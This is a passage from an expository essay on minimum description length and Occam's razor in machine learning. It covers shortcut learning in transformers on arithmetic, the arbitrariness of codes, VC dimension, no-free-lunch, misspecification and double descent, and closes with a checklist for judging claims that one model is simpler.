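For a 1,000-bit rule, 10,000 examples and 99% confidence, this bound is 7%. The square-root bound in the previous section gives 19% because it also allows for models that make training errors. A standard transformer can provably reconstruct what the recursive one would see, using a constant number of extra layers and a constant factor more parameters. Letting the transformer read everything therefore lengthens the description of the right rule by at most a constant factor, and loosens the bound by about as much.

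A shorter rule that fits the training data can still fail on problems outside the training domain. Yang, Li and colleagues prove that if a rule that reads the whole text fits the training data and is shorter than the shortest such rule that reads only the current subproblem, it must depend on something outside that subproblem. Otherwise, applying it to the subproblem alone would give a rule of the second kind that is shorter than the shortest one, which is a contradiction. Such a rule gives a wrong answer to at least one subproblem from its own training data when that subproblem appears by itself.

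To test this, they trained six-layer transformers to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions whose answers are single digits. Training used only computations of up to 595 tokens, and the tests included longer ones:

| Length of the computation, relative to the training limit | Recursive model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 99.3% | 24.5% |
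| 2 to 2.5 | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| 3 to 5 | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| Over 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

At twice the training length, the standard model does about as well as guessing one of the ten digits at random. To find out what such models learn instead of the arithmetic, Yang, Li and colleagues planted shortcuts in the training data. In one version, a value returned early in the computation always equalled the final answer. In another, whether the answer's position in the text was odd or even revealed the answer. In all six versions, the standard model answered at least 99.7% of ordinary test problems correctly. When the shortcut no longer matched the answer, the model's accuracy fell to between 0.3% and 14.7%, and between 70% and 99% of its answers followed the shortcut. The recursive model, which had no access to the shortcuts, remained at least 86% accurate.

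Nobody measured the description length of these transformers, so the experiments show that the standard model tended to learn the shortcut but don't establish that the shortcut was shorter in bits. In coding terms, the recursive design amounts to a different code with no codeword for any rule that reads outside the current subproblem. Its advantage in new domains comes from that restriction, not from a shorter description as such. The guarantee covers only subproblems that appeared in training. In the longest computations, the subproblems were longer than any the recursive model had seen, and its accuracy fell too.

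## Reasons to prefer the shorter description, and cases where it misleads

In the arithmetic experiments above, the recursive model handled long computations because its design works like a code that has no codeword for the wrong rules. Much of its success therefore came from the choice of code, and critics of MDL suspect that this is always the case.

### Anyone can invent a code

Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, describe a code that names a function by its place in an agreed list. Function 23 takes about 5 bits and function 4,341,134 takes about 22. Swapping their places would swap their code lengths, so a function's simplicity under this code seems to depend only on where it appears in the list.

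The usual reply is that the sender and receiver must agree on the list before they see the data. Suppose the sender finds that function 4,341,134 fits best and wants to move it to place 23. The receiver can't decode the message without knowing about the swap, and naming both places takes about 27 bits, more than the 17 that the swap saves. The sender can legitimately try several codes and use whichever gives the shortest message, as long as the bits needed to identify that code are counted. With 1,000 codes agreed in advance, that adds 10 bits.

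The second part of the reply is that there are few short codewords. Suppose the data are 100 yes-or-no labels produced by coin tosses. Any one function has a probability of 2^−100 of matching them all, so the probability that at least one of the first million functions in a list matches is at most about 2^−80. This bound holds for any ordering of the list chosen without seeing the labels. Two people with different lists may pick different functions, and both have good reason to think their fit isn't luck.

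Philosophers call one objection to preferring simple families of curves the subfamily problem. After seeing the data, one can always take a wiggly curve that passes through every point and define a family containing only that curve, which then counts as maximally simple. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, answers that the guarantees of learning theory concern probabilities before anyone draws the data. Nobody could have expected this curve to fit before seeing the points, so the guarantees don't cover it.

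Grünwald also replies that if we compare a few families of models for which the normalised maximum likelihood code exists, we have no choice of code left to make. Reparameterising a family doesn't change its code lengths.

The choice of model can still depend on how we divide a large family into smaller ones. Suppose we have 30 bits with the same proportions as the string in the Markov chain example, where a one follows 90% of the ones and 40% of the zeros. The biased coin is the natural one-parameter family inside the first-order chains. Another, which Grünwald gives as an example, is the family of "sticky" chains, in which each bit repeats the previous one with a fixed probability. If each parameter takes half of log₂ n bits, the total description lengths are 24.1 bits for the biased coin, 22.0 for the first-order chain and 21.5 for the sticky chain. We would therefore choose the two-parameter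 first-order chain if we compared it only with the coin, but the one-parameter sticky chain if we listed that instead of the coin.

Grünwald accepts this arbitrariness as unavoidable and considers it much milder than a free choice of code. This view seems right for small statistical models. It is less reassuring for neural networks, because nobody can compute a normalised maximum likelihood code for them, so the choice of code is still open.

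### Does simplicity do any work?

A more serious objection is that, even if the code is fixed before seeing the data, the error bound gives no reason to assign short codewords to simple models, because it holds for any prefix code. If a code gives short codewords to simple networks, we can swap them with the longer codewords of an equal number of complicated networks. The proof still holds, and the complicated networks now have the tight guarantees.

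The computer scientist Pedro Domingos made this argument in 1999, and Sterkenburg (2023) describes it in an earlier paper also called *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*. Domingos separates two versions of Occam's razor. The first recommends simple models because they are easier to understand and use, and he accepts it. The second holds that, of two models with the same training error, the simpler one will probably have the lower error on new data. Domingos denies that learning theory supports this second version. The theorems show that if we choose a small set of models before seeing the data, and one of them fits the data well, it will probably fit new data well too. They don't show which small set to choose.

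Judea Pearl, who derived guarantees of this kind in 1978, wrote that "the role of simplicity was only incidental to the analysis". Any other set with the same number of models would have given the same results. In 2020, Daniel Herrmann described an "Anti-Occam algorithm", which chooses from a small set of models with long descriptions and has a similar guarantee.

A calculation in Shalizi's *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* shows that the evidence for a classifier depends on how many alternatives the search considered, not on how complicated the classifier's formula is. Suppose a classifier gets a million independent examples right. If its true error rate were one in 100,000, the probability of this would be about 0.000045. If it was the first classifier anyone tried, its true error rate is almost certainly lower than that. But if someone tried ten million classifiers, all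 with that error rate, about 450 of them would get every example right by luck.

The objection is correct about the theorem. A short description protects against models that fit by luck because short descriptions are scarce, and any equally scarce label assigned beforehand would protect equally well. But some codes are more useful than others. A code with short codewords for contorted networks gives valid guarantees that are nearly always worthless, because the networks that fit real data well will have long codewords in it. Whether a code gives short codewords to the models that fit depends on both the code and the data, and has to be tested. When a general-purpose code gives a well-fitting model a short description, that is real evidence that the fit is not luck, and a code designed for contorted networks would hardly ever provide such evidence.

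### A case for Occam's razor that doesn't assume a simple world

Sterkenburg, a philosopher, tries to use learning theory to give a stronger justification for preferring simplicity. He attaches simplicity to families of models instead of single models. A family's VC dimension, which measures how flexibly it can fit labels, doesn't depend on how the models are written down. It also differs from the number of parameters. The sine curves sin(αx) have a single parameter α but infinite VC dimension, because for any number of suitably placed points, some α can separate them however they are labelled.

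For the training error of every model in a family to be a reliable sign of its true error, whatever the source of the data, the family must have a finite VC dimension. A smaller VC dimension gives a stronger guarantee, which is a reason to keep the family small. Taken alone, this advice would lead to a family with one model, so we need knowledge of the subject to justify including more. The advice is also little help with neural networks, whose families are enormous.

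For large families, Sterkenburg uses structural risk minimisation. This method divides the family into a sequence of subfamilies, each with a finite VC dimension, and chooses the model with the lowest sum of training error and a penalty. The penalty grows with the VC dimension of the smallest subfamily that contains the model, and with the number of bits needed to name that subfamily. If every subfamily contains exactly one model, the VC dimension term disappears, leaving the description-length bound.

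Preferring the earlier subfamilies looks circular because we choose their order, so the method should do well only if the truth happens to lie in an early one. Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues gave some support for this in 2022, when they proved guarantees for structural risk minimisation that need fewer examples than those for plain minimisation of the training error if the source is simple, and more if it is complex.

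Sterkenburg's answer uses an idea that Grünwald calls luckiness. Suppose a code gives each of 2^1,000 models a 1,000-bit codeword. Before seeing the data, we pick any 2^100 of them as favourites and add one bit to the front of each codeword to mark whether the model is a favourite. Favourites can now be described in 101 bits, and the rest take 1,001. With 60,000 examples and 99% confidence, the basic bound allows a generalisation gap of 0.076 for a 1,000-bit model. If the model that fits is a favourite, the allowed gap falls to 0.025. Otherwise, it rises by 0.00004. Because a good guess tightens the bound a lot and a bad one barely loosens it, guessing makes sense even if we have no faith in the guess.

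The same happens with VC dimensions. Sterkenburg considers 100 nested subfamilies with dimensions from 1 to 100. The formula gives 95 of them a tighter guarantee than it gives the undivided family, and the guarantee for the 25th is almost twice as tight.

Luck is little comfort to the unlucky, since the guarantee for the undivided family may have been too weak to use in the first place. Here Sterkenburg points out that the result itself reveals which case we are in. A model from an early subfamily with a low training error is probably good. If the training error is high, the early subfamilies are probably unsuitable, and if the method picks a model from far down the sequence, the order was a bad guess. In the last two cases we should go back and think again. (A new order that we devise after looking at the data needs fresh data, however, or we are back to inventing codes to suit.)

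The argument has a gap, as Sterkenburg acknowledges, because no theorem shows that every method with such a guarantee must trade fit for simplicity. A proof does show that minimising the training error alone is not enough if the family's VC dimension is infinite. It uses a source whose labels follow a rule but are wrong a third of the time. Many inputs appear only once in the sample, so minimising the training error over a family that can fit anything reproduces their wrong labels.

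The argument covers yes-or-no classification with independent examples, and Sterkenburg doesn't claim that it explains techniques such as early stopping. It is still the best available defence of the practice. It justifies trying small families before large ones, as a prefix code does. It doesn't support the feeling that an elegant model is more likely to be true, because the favoured models in the example above could be any 2^100 models.

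### Simple models of a complex world

The critic Geoffrey Webb asked in the 1990s, "What good are simple models of a complex world?" Grünwald replies that MDL is a strategy for choosing models from limited data. The strategy may be clever or stupid, but using it doesn't require believing that the world is simple.

Grünwald's example is a source in which y equals e^x plus random noise, with x between −1 and 1. No polynomial equals e^x, so every polynomial model is wrong. Suppose the values of x are evenly spread, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and each coefficient takes half of log₂ n bits. On average, the shortest total description then uses these polynomials:

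| Number of data points | Polynomial with the shortest description |
|---|---|
| Up to about 20 | Straight line |
| About 20 to 2,400 | Quadratic |
| About 2,400 to 260,000 | Cubic |
| Above about 260,000 | Fourth degree or higher |

The chosen model keeps getting more complex as more data arrive, and it comes as close to e^x as we like. Choosing the straight line for 15 points doesn't mean believing that the relation is straight. The best straight line is also only slightly less accurate than the exact curve, with a typical error of 0.526 on new points compared with 0.5. A polynomial of degree 14 would pass through all 15 points but could be far off between them.

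Grünwald points out that when a model family is too simple, its best-fitting member usually predicts new data about as well as its fit suggests, but when a family is too complex for the amount of data, its best-fitting member can do far worse. This is a good reason to prefer simpler families when data are scarce. The reason weakens as data accumulate, and MDL then no longer favours simpler families.

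### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems seem to undermine every preference among models, including the preference for shorter descriptions. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf explain them with a finite set of inputs. Suppose there are ten inputs and we have seen the yes-or-no labels of seven. The other three can be labelled in eight ways. Whatever we predict, one of these labellings makes us right three times, three make us right twice, three make us right once and one makes us wrong every time. Averaged over all eight, we make 1.5 mistakes, the same as we would expect from tossing a coin. A learner that always prefers the longest description does as well on this average as one that prefers the shortest.

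Averaged over all strings of n binary digits, no code uses fewer than n bits, so leaving the strings uncompressed is optimal. Any code that gives some strings shorter descriptions than others averages more than n bits. The biased-coin code that compressed the lopsided sequence averages 1.32 bits per digit over all strings.

Averaging is not the only cause of the problem. For any classifier and any fixed number of training examples, there is a source with perfectly predictable labels on which the classifier's expected error is as close to 50% as we like.

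We can avoid this problem by rejecting the assumption that all sources deserve equal weight. Most of the labellings in that average have no pattern, as if someone had tossed a coin for each input, so the labels we have seen don't help us predict the rest. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf conclude that learning needs an assumption that excludes such cases, for instance that similar inputs tend to have similar labels.

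There is good evidence that the data people care about have some structure. The compressor gzip, which is older than the Wikipedia file that Delétang and colleagues used, saves more than five billion bits on that file, whereas the chance of saving even 20 bits on coin tosses is about one in a million. This doesn't prove that tomorrow's text will resemble today's, but no method of learning from examples can prove that, so the limitation isn't specific to MDL.

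Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) that a general recipe such as "minimise the training error within this family" can be justified relative to the family one supplies, but that no particular family is justified for every source. In MDL terms, we can justify choosing the shortest description under a given code, but the theory doesn't determine which code to use.

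### When every candidate is wrong

The polynomials were all false models too, and MDL handled them well. But MDL can also go badly wrong when the models are false, and more data doesn't always help. *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* (Grünwald and Langford, 2004) gives an example.

In a version with round numbers, each example has a yes-or-no label and an endless numbered list of yes-or-no features. Each candidate model picks one feature and predicts that the label equals it, apart from mistakes at some constant rate. On the 60% of examples that are easy, every feature equals the label. On the other 40%, feature 1 is right three times out of four and every other feature half the time. Feature 1 is therefore wrong on 10% of all examples and every other feature on 20%, so a good method should choose feature 1.

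Suppose there are 1,000 examples, 400 of them hard. Features 2, 3, 4 and so on are just guessing on the hard examples, but the list is endless, and somewhere around position 2^400 there will be one that guessed right all 400 times. The description lengths are:

| Model | Bits to name the feature | Bits for the mistake rate | Bits for the labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 | 5 | 469 | 475 |
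| The lucky feature | about 418 | 5 | 0 | about 423 |

MDL chooses the lucky feature, which will be wrong on 20% of new examples. With a million examples, it favours that feature more strongly, because the description is about 400,000 bits long, against 469,000 for the alternative. Using twice as many bits for each position in the list would prevent the error here, but MDL would make the same error if the two error rates were 5% and 6.5%.

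This happens because every candidate assumes that mistakes are equally likely on all examples, when they occur only on the hard ones, which are recognisable because the features disagree. A model that used this fact with feature 1 would need about 325 bits for the labels. Its total description would be much shorter than the lucky feature's, so MDL would choose it if it were among the candidates.

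One fix is to multiply the bits for the labels by a weight below 1. At a weight of one half, feature 1 totals about 241 bits and the lucky feature still takes 423. Any weight below about 0.85 gives the right answer in this example. But the weighted sum is no longer the length of a message, someone has to choose the weight, and a low weight makes the method slower to accept real patterns. At one half, a faint pattern needs at least twice as much data before it is worth describing.

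The error bound doesn't have this problem. With 99% confidence, it limits the error of feature 1 to 15% and that of the lucky feature to 38%. Both limits are true, and choosing the feature with the lower limit gives the right one. Minimising the total description length is riskier than minimising the error bound when the models are false.

Grünwald says that people have seen MDL do badly in practice for this reason, which he finds ironic because Rissanen designed the method not to need a true model. In at least one reported case, though, the problem went away when other researchers used a more sensible code. It is hard to say how much this matters for language models. None of them is the true source of human text, so one condition for the problem is met. But the problem also requires a vast number of candidates that fit by luck, and testing on a few thousand held-out examples would show that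 the selected model was one of them.

### More parameters than examples

As the number of parameters in a modern network grows, its error on new data often falls, rises to a peak near the point where the model can just fit every training example, then falls again. This pattern, known as double descent, seems to refute the classical statistical view that each extra parameter adds complexity.

Linear regression shows how it happens. Take 100 noisy examples whose inputs consist of independent bell-curve features. With fewer than 100 parameters, there is a single best fit. With more than 100, endlessly many settings fit the data exactly, and the usual procedure returns the one with the smallest coefficients. A standard formula gives the error on new data that comes from fitting the noise, as a multiple of the noise variance:

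| Parameters | Error from fitting the noise |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 |

Near 100 parameters, the model has just enough freedom to chase every accident in the data, and it needs huge coefficients to do so. With 1,000, it can fit the same accidents with many tiny adjustments that hardly affect its predictions elsewhere. (The table leaves out the part of the true pattern that a model with more parameters than examples misses, which can be large.)

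A penalty of half of log₂ n bits per parameter can't capture this. With 100 examples, it gives the 50-parameter model 166 bits and the 1,000-parameter model 3,322. Normalised maximum likelihood does no better. The 1,000-parameter model has more parameters than examples and fits every possible dataset exactly, so its parametric complexity is infinite.

*Revisiting minimum description length complexity in overparameterized models* (Dwivedi, Singh and colleagues, 2020) proposes a measure, MDL-COMP, that stays finite. It is based on ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large coefficients to the squared error. Each penalty strength gives a code that favours small coefficients. MDL-COMP is the smallest average number of extra bits per example that any of these codes uses compared with the code of the true source.

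For a linear model with randomly drawn inputs, MDL-COMP grows in proportion to the number of parameters as long as there are fewer parameters than examples. Beyond that point it grows only with the logarithm of the number of parameters, so going from a thousand parameters to a million roughly doubles it. Intuitively, 100 examples can determine at most 100 directions in the space of coefficients. The remaining directions stay at zero, and a code that favours small coefficients uses few bits on them. MDL-COMP also depends on how the inputs vary and how strong the pattern is compared with the noise, which the parameter count does not reflect.

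The researchers suggest that double descent may result from using a poor estimator. The peak in the table comes from fitting the noise exactly, and a well-chosen ridge penalty prevents this. They also derived a version of the measure computable from data and used it to choose the strength of the penalty. This method was competitive with cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data, and sometimes beat it when data were scarce. It also takes less computation, because it needs one fit per penalty strength instead of several.

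This answers the narrow complaint that MDL must penalise large models, but it doesn't settle the matter for generative networks. The theory covers linear regression and its kernel-based extensions, and the link to error is proven for the same inputs with new noise, not for new inputs. Defining the measure also requires knowing the true source of the data, though the practical version doesn't.

Sterkenburg also leaves double descent open, because large networks often predict well without any explicit penalty on complexity. Mikhail Belkin, who has studied such networks, thinks that a new theory will rest on "a very pure form of Occam's razor". If so, the theory will have to measure simplicity by something other than the number of parameters.

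### Upper limits don't make a ranking

Any description length computed for a network is an upper limit, because a cleverer code may be shorter. Guarantees about performance on new data still hold, since they apply to whatever code one has. But this uncertainty is a serious problem when deciding which of two models is simpler, because the one with the longer known code may have a shorter code that nobody has found.

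Suppose the shortest code found for model A takes 12 megabytes and the shortest found for model B takes 15. These are only upper bounds on the models' shortest descriptions, so if someone then finds an 11-megabyte code for B, the ranking reverses although neither model has changed. For example, quantisation makes large language models look more complex than small ones, but the prequential code reversed that order at equal loss.

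A lower limit on the length of A's description would help. There is no general way to obtain one, but it is possible when a network has memorised random labels. If we add 10,000 inputs with coin-toss labels to the training set and the network reproduces all the labels, then anyone who has the network and the inputs can recover the labels. Coin tosses hardly ever compress, so under any code fixed beforehand the network's description is almost certainly longer than 9,980 bits. If another network has an 8,000-bit description, that description is almost certainly the shorter one. This only helps with small networks, because a lower limit of about 10,000 bits is too small to be useful when a description may take megabytes.

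A long description is also poor evidence that a model will generalise badly. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024) gives an example of a learning method that generalises even though most guarantees based on KL divergence fail to predict it. A guarantee based on stability, meaning that the learned model changes little when a single training example changes, does predict it.

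### What to ask of a claim that one model is simpler

Much of the trouble above is easy to detect if the person making the comparison reports a little more than two numbers. A reader should ask for the following:

- **How many codes they tried, and when they chose them.** If they picked the best of 1,000 codes, they should have added 10 bits. If they designed the code after looking at the data, the description length gives no guarantee for those data.
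- **The same measurement on random data.** A model trained on coin-toss labels should show no saving over writing the labels out. If it does, something has leaked into the code, such as a starting network that had already seen the labels.
- **A second code that works differently.** Quantised weights and a code based on training fail in different ways. If they put the two models in opposite orders, the ranking is open.
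- **Equal effort on both models.** A team that spends months compressing its own model and an afternoon on its rival's will find its own simpler. Each improvement to the code should go to both.
- **The size of the difference compared with recent improvements.** If a better code has just shortened one of the models by 40%, a lead of 10% means very little.
- **The choice with the data at half weight.** If halving the weight of the data changes the winner, the models may all be wrong in a way that matters, or there may be too little data to tell.
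- **The loss on held-out data, next to the description length.** This catches the lucky feature straight away. It also shows whether the description length predicts anything that an ordinary validation set wouldn't have predicted more cheaply.
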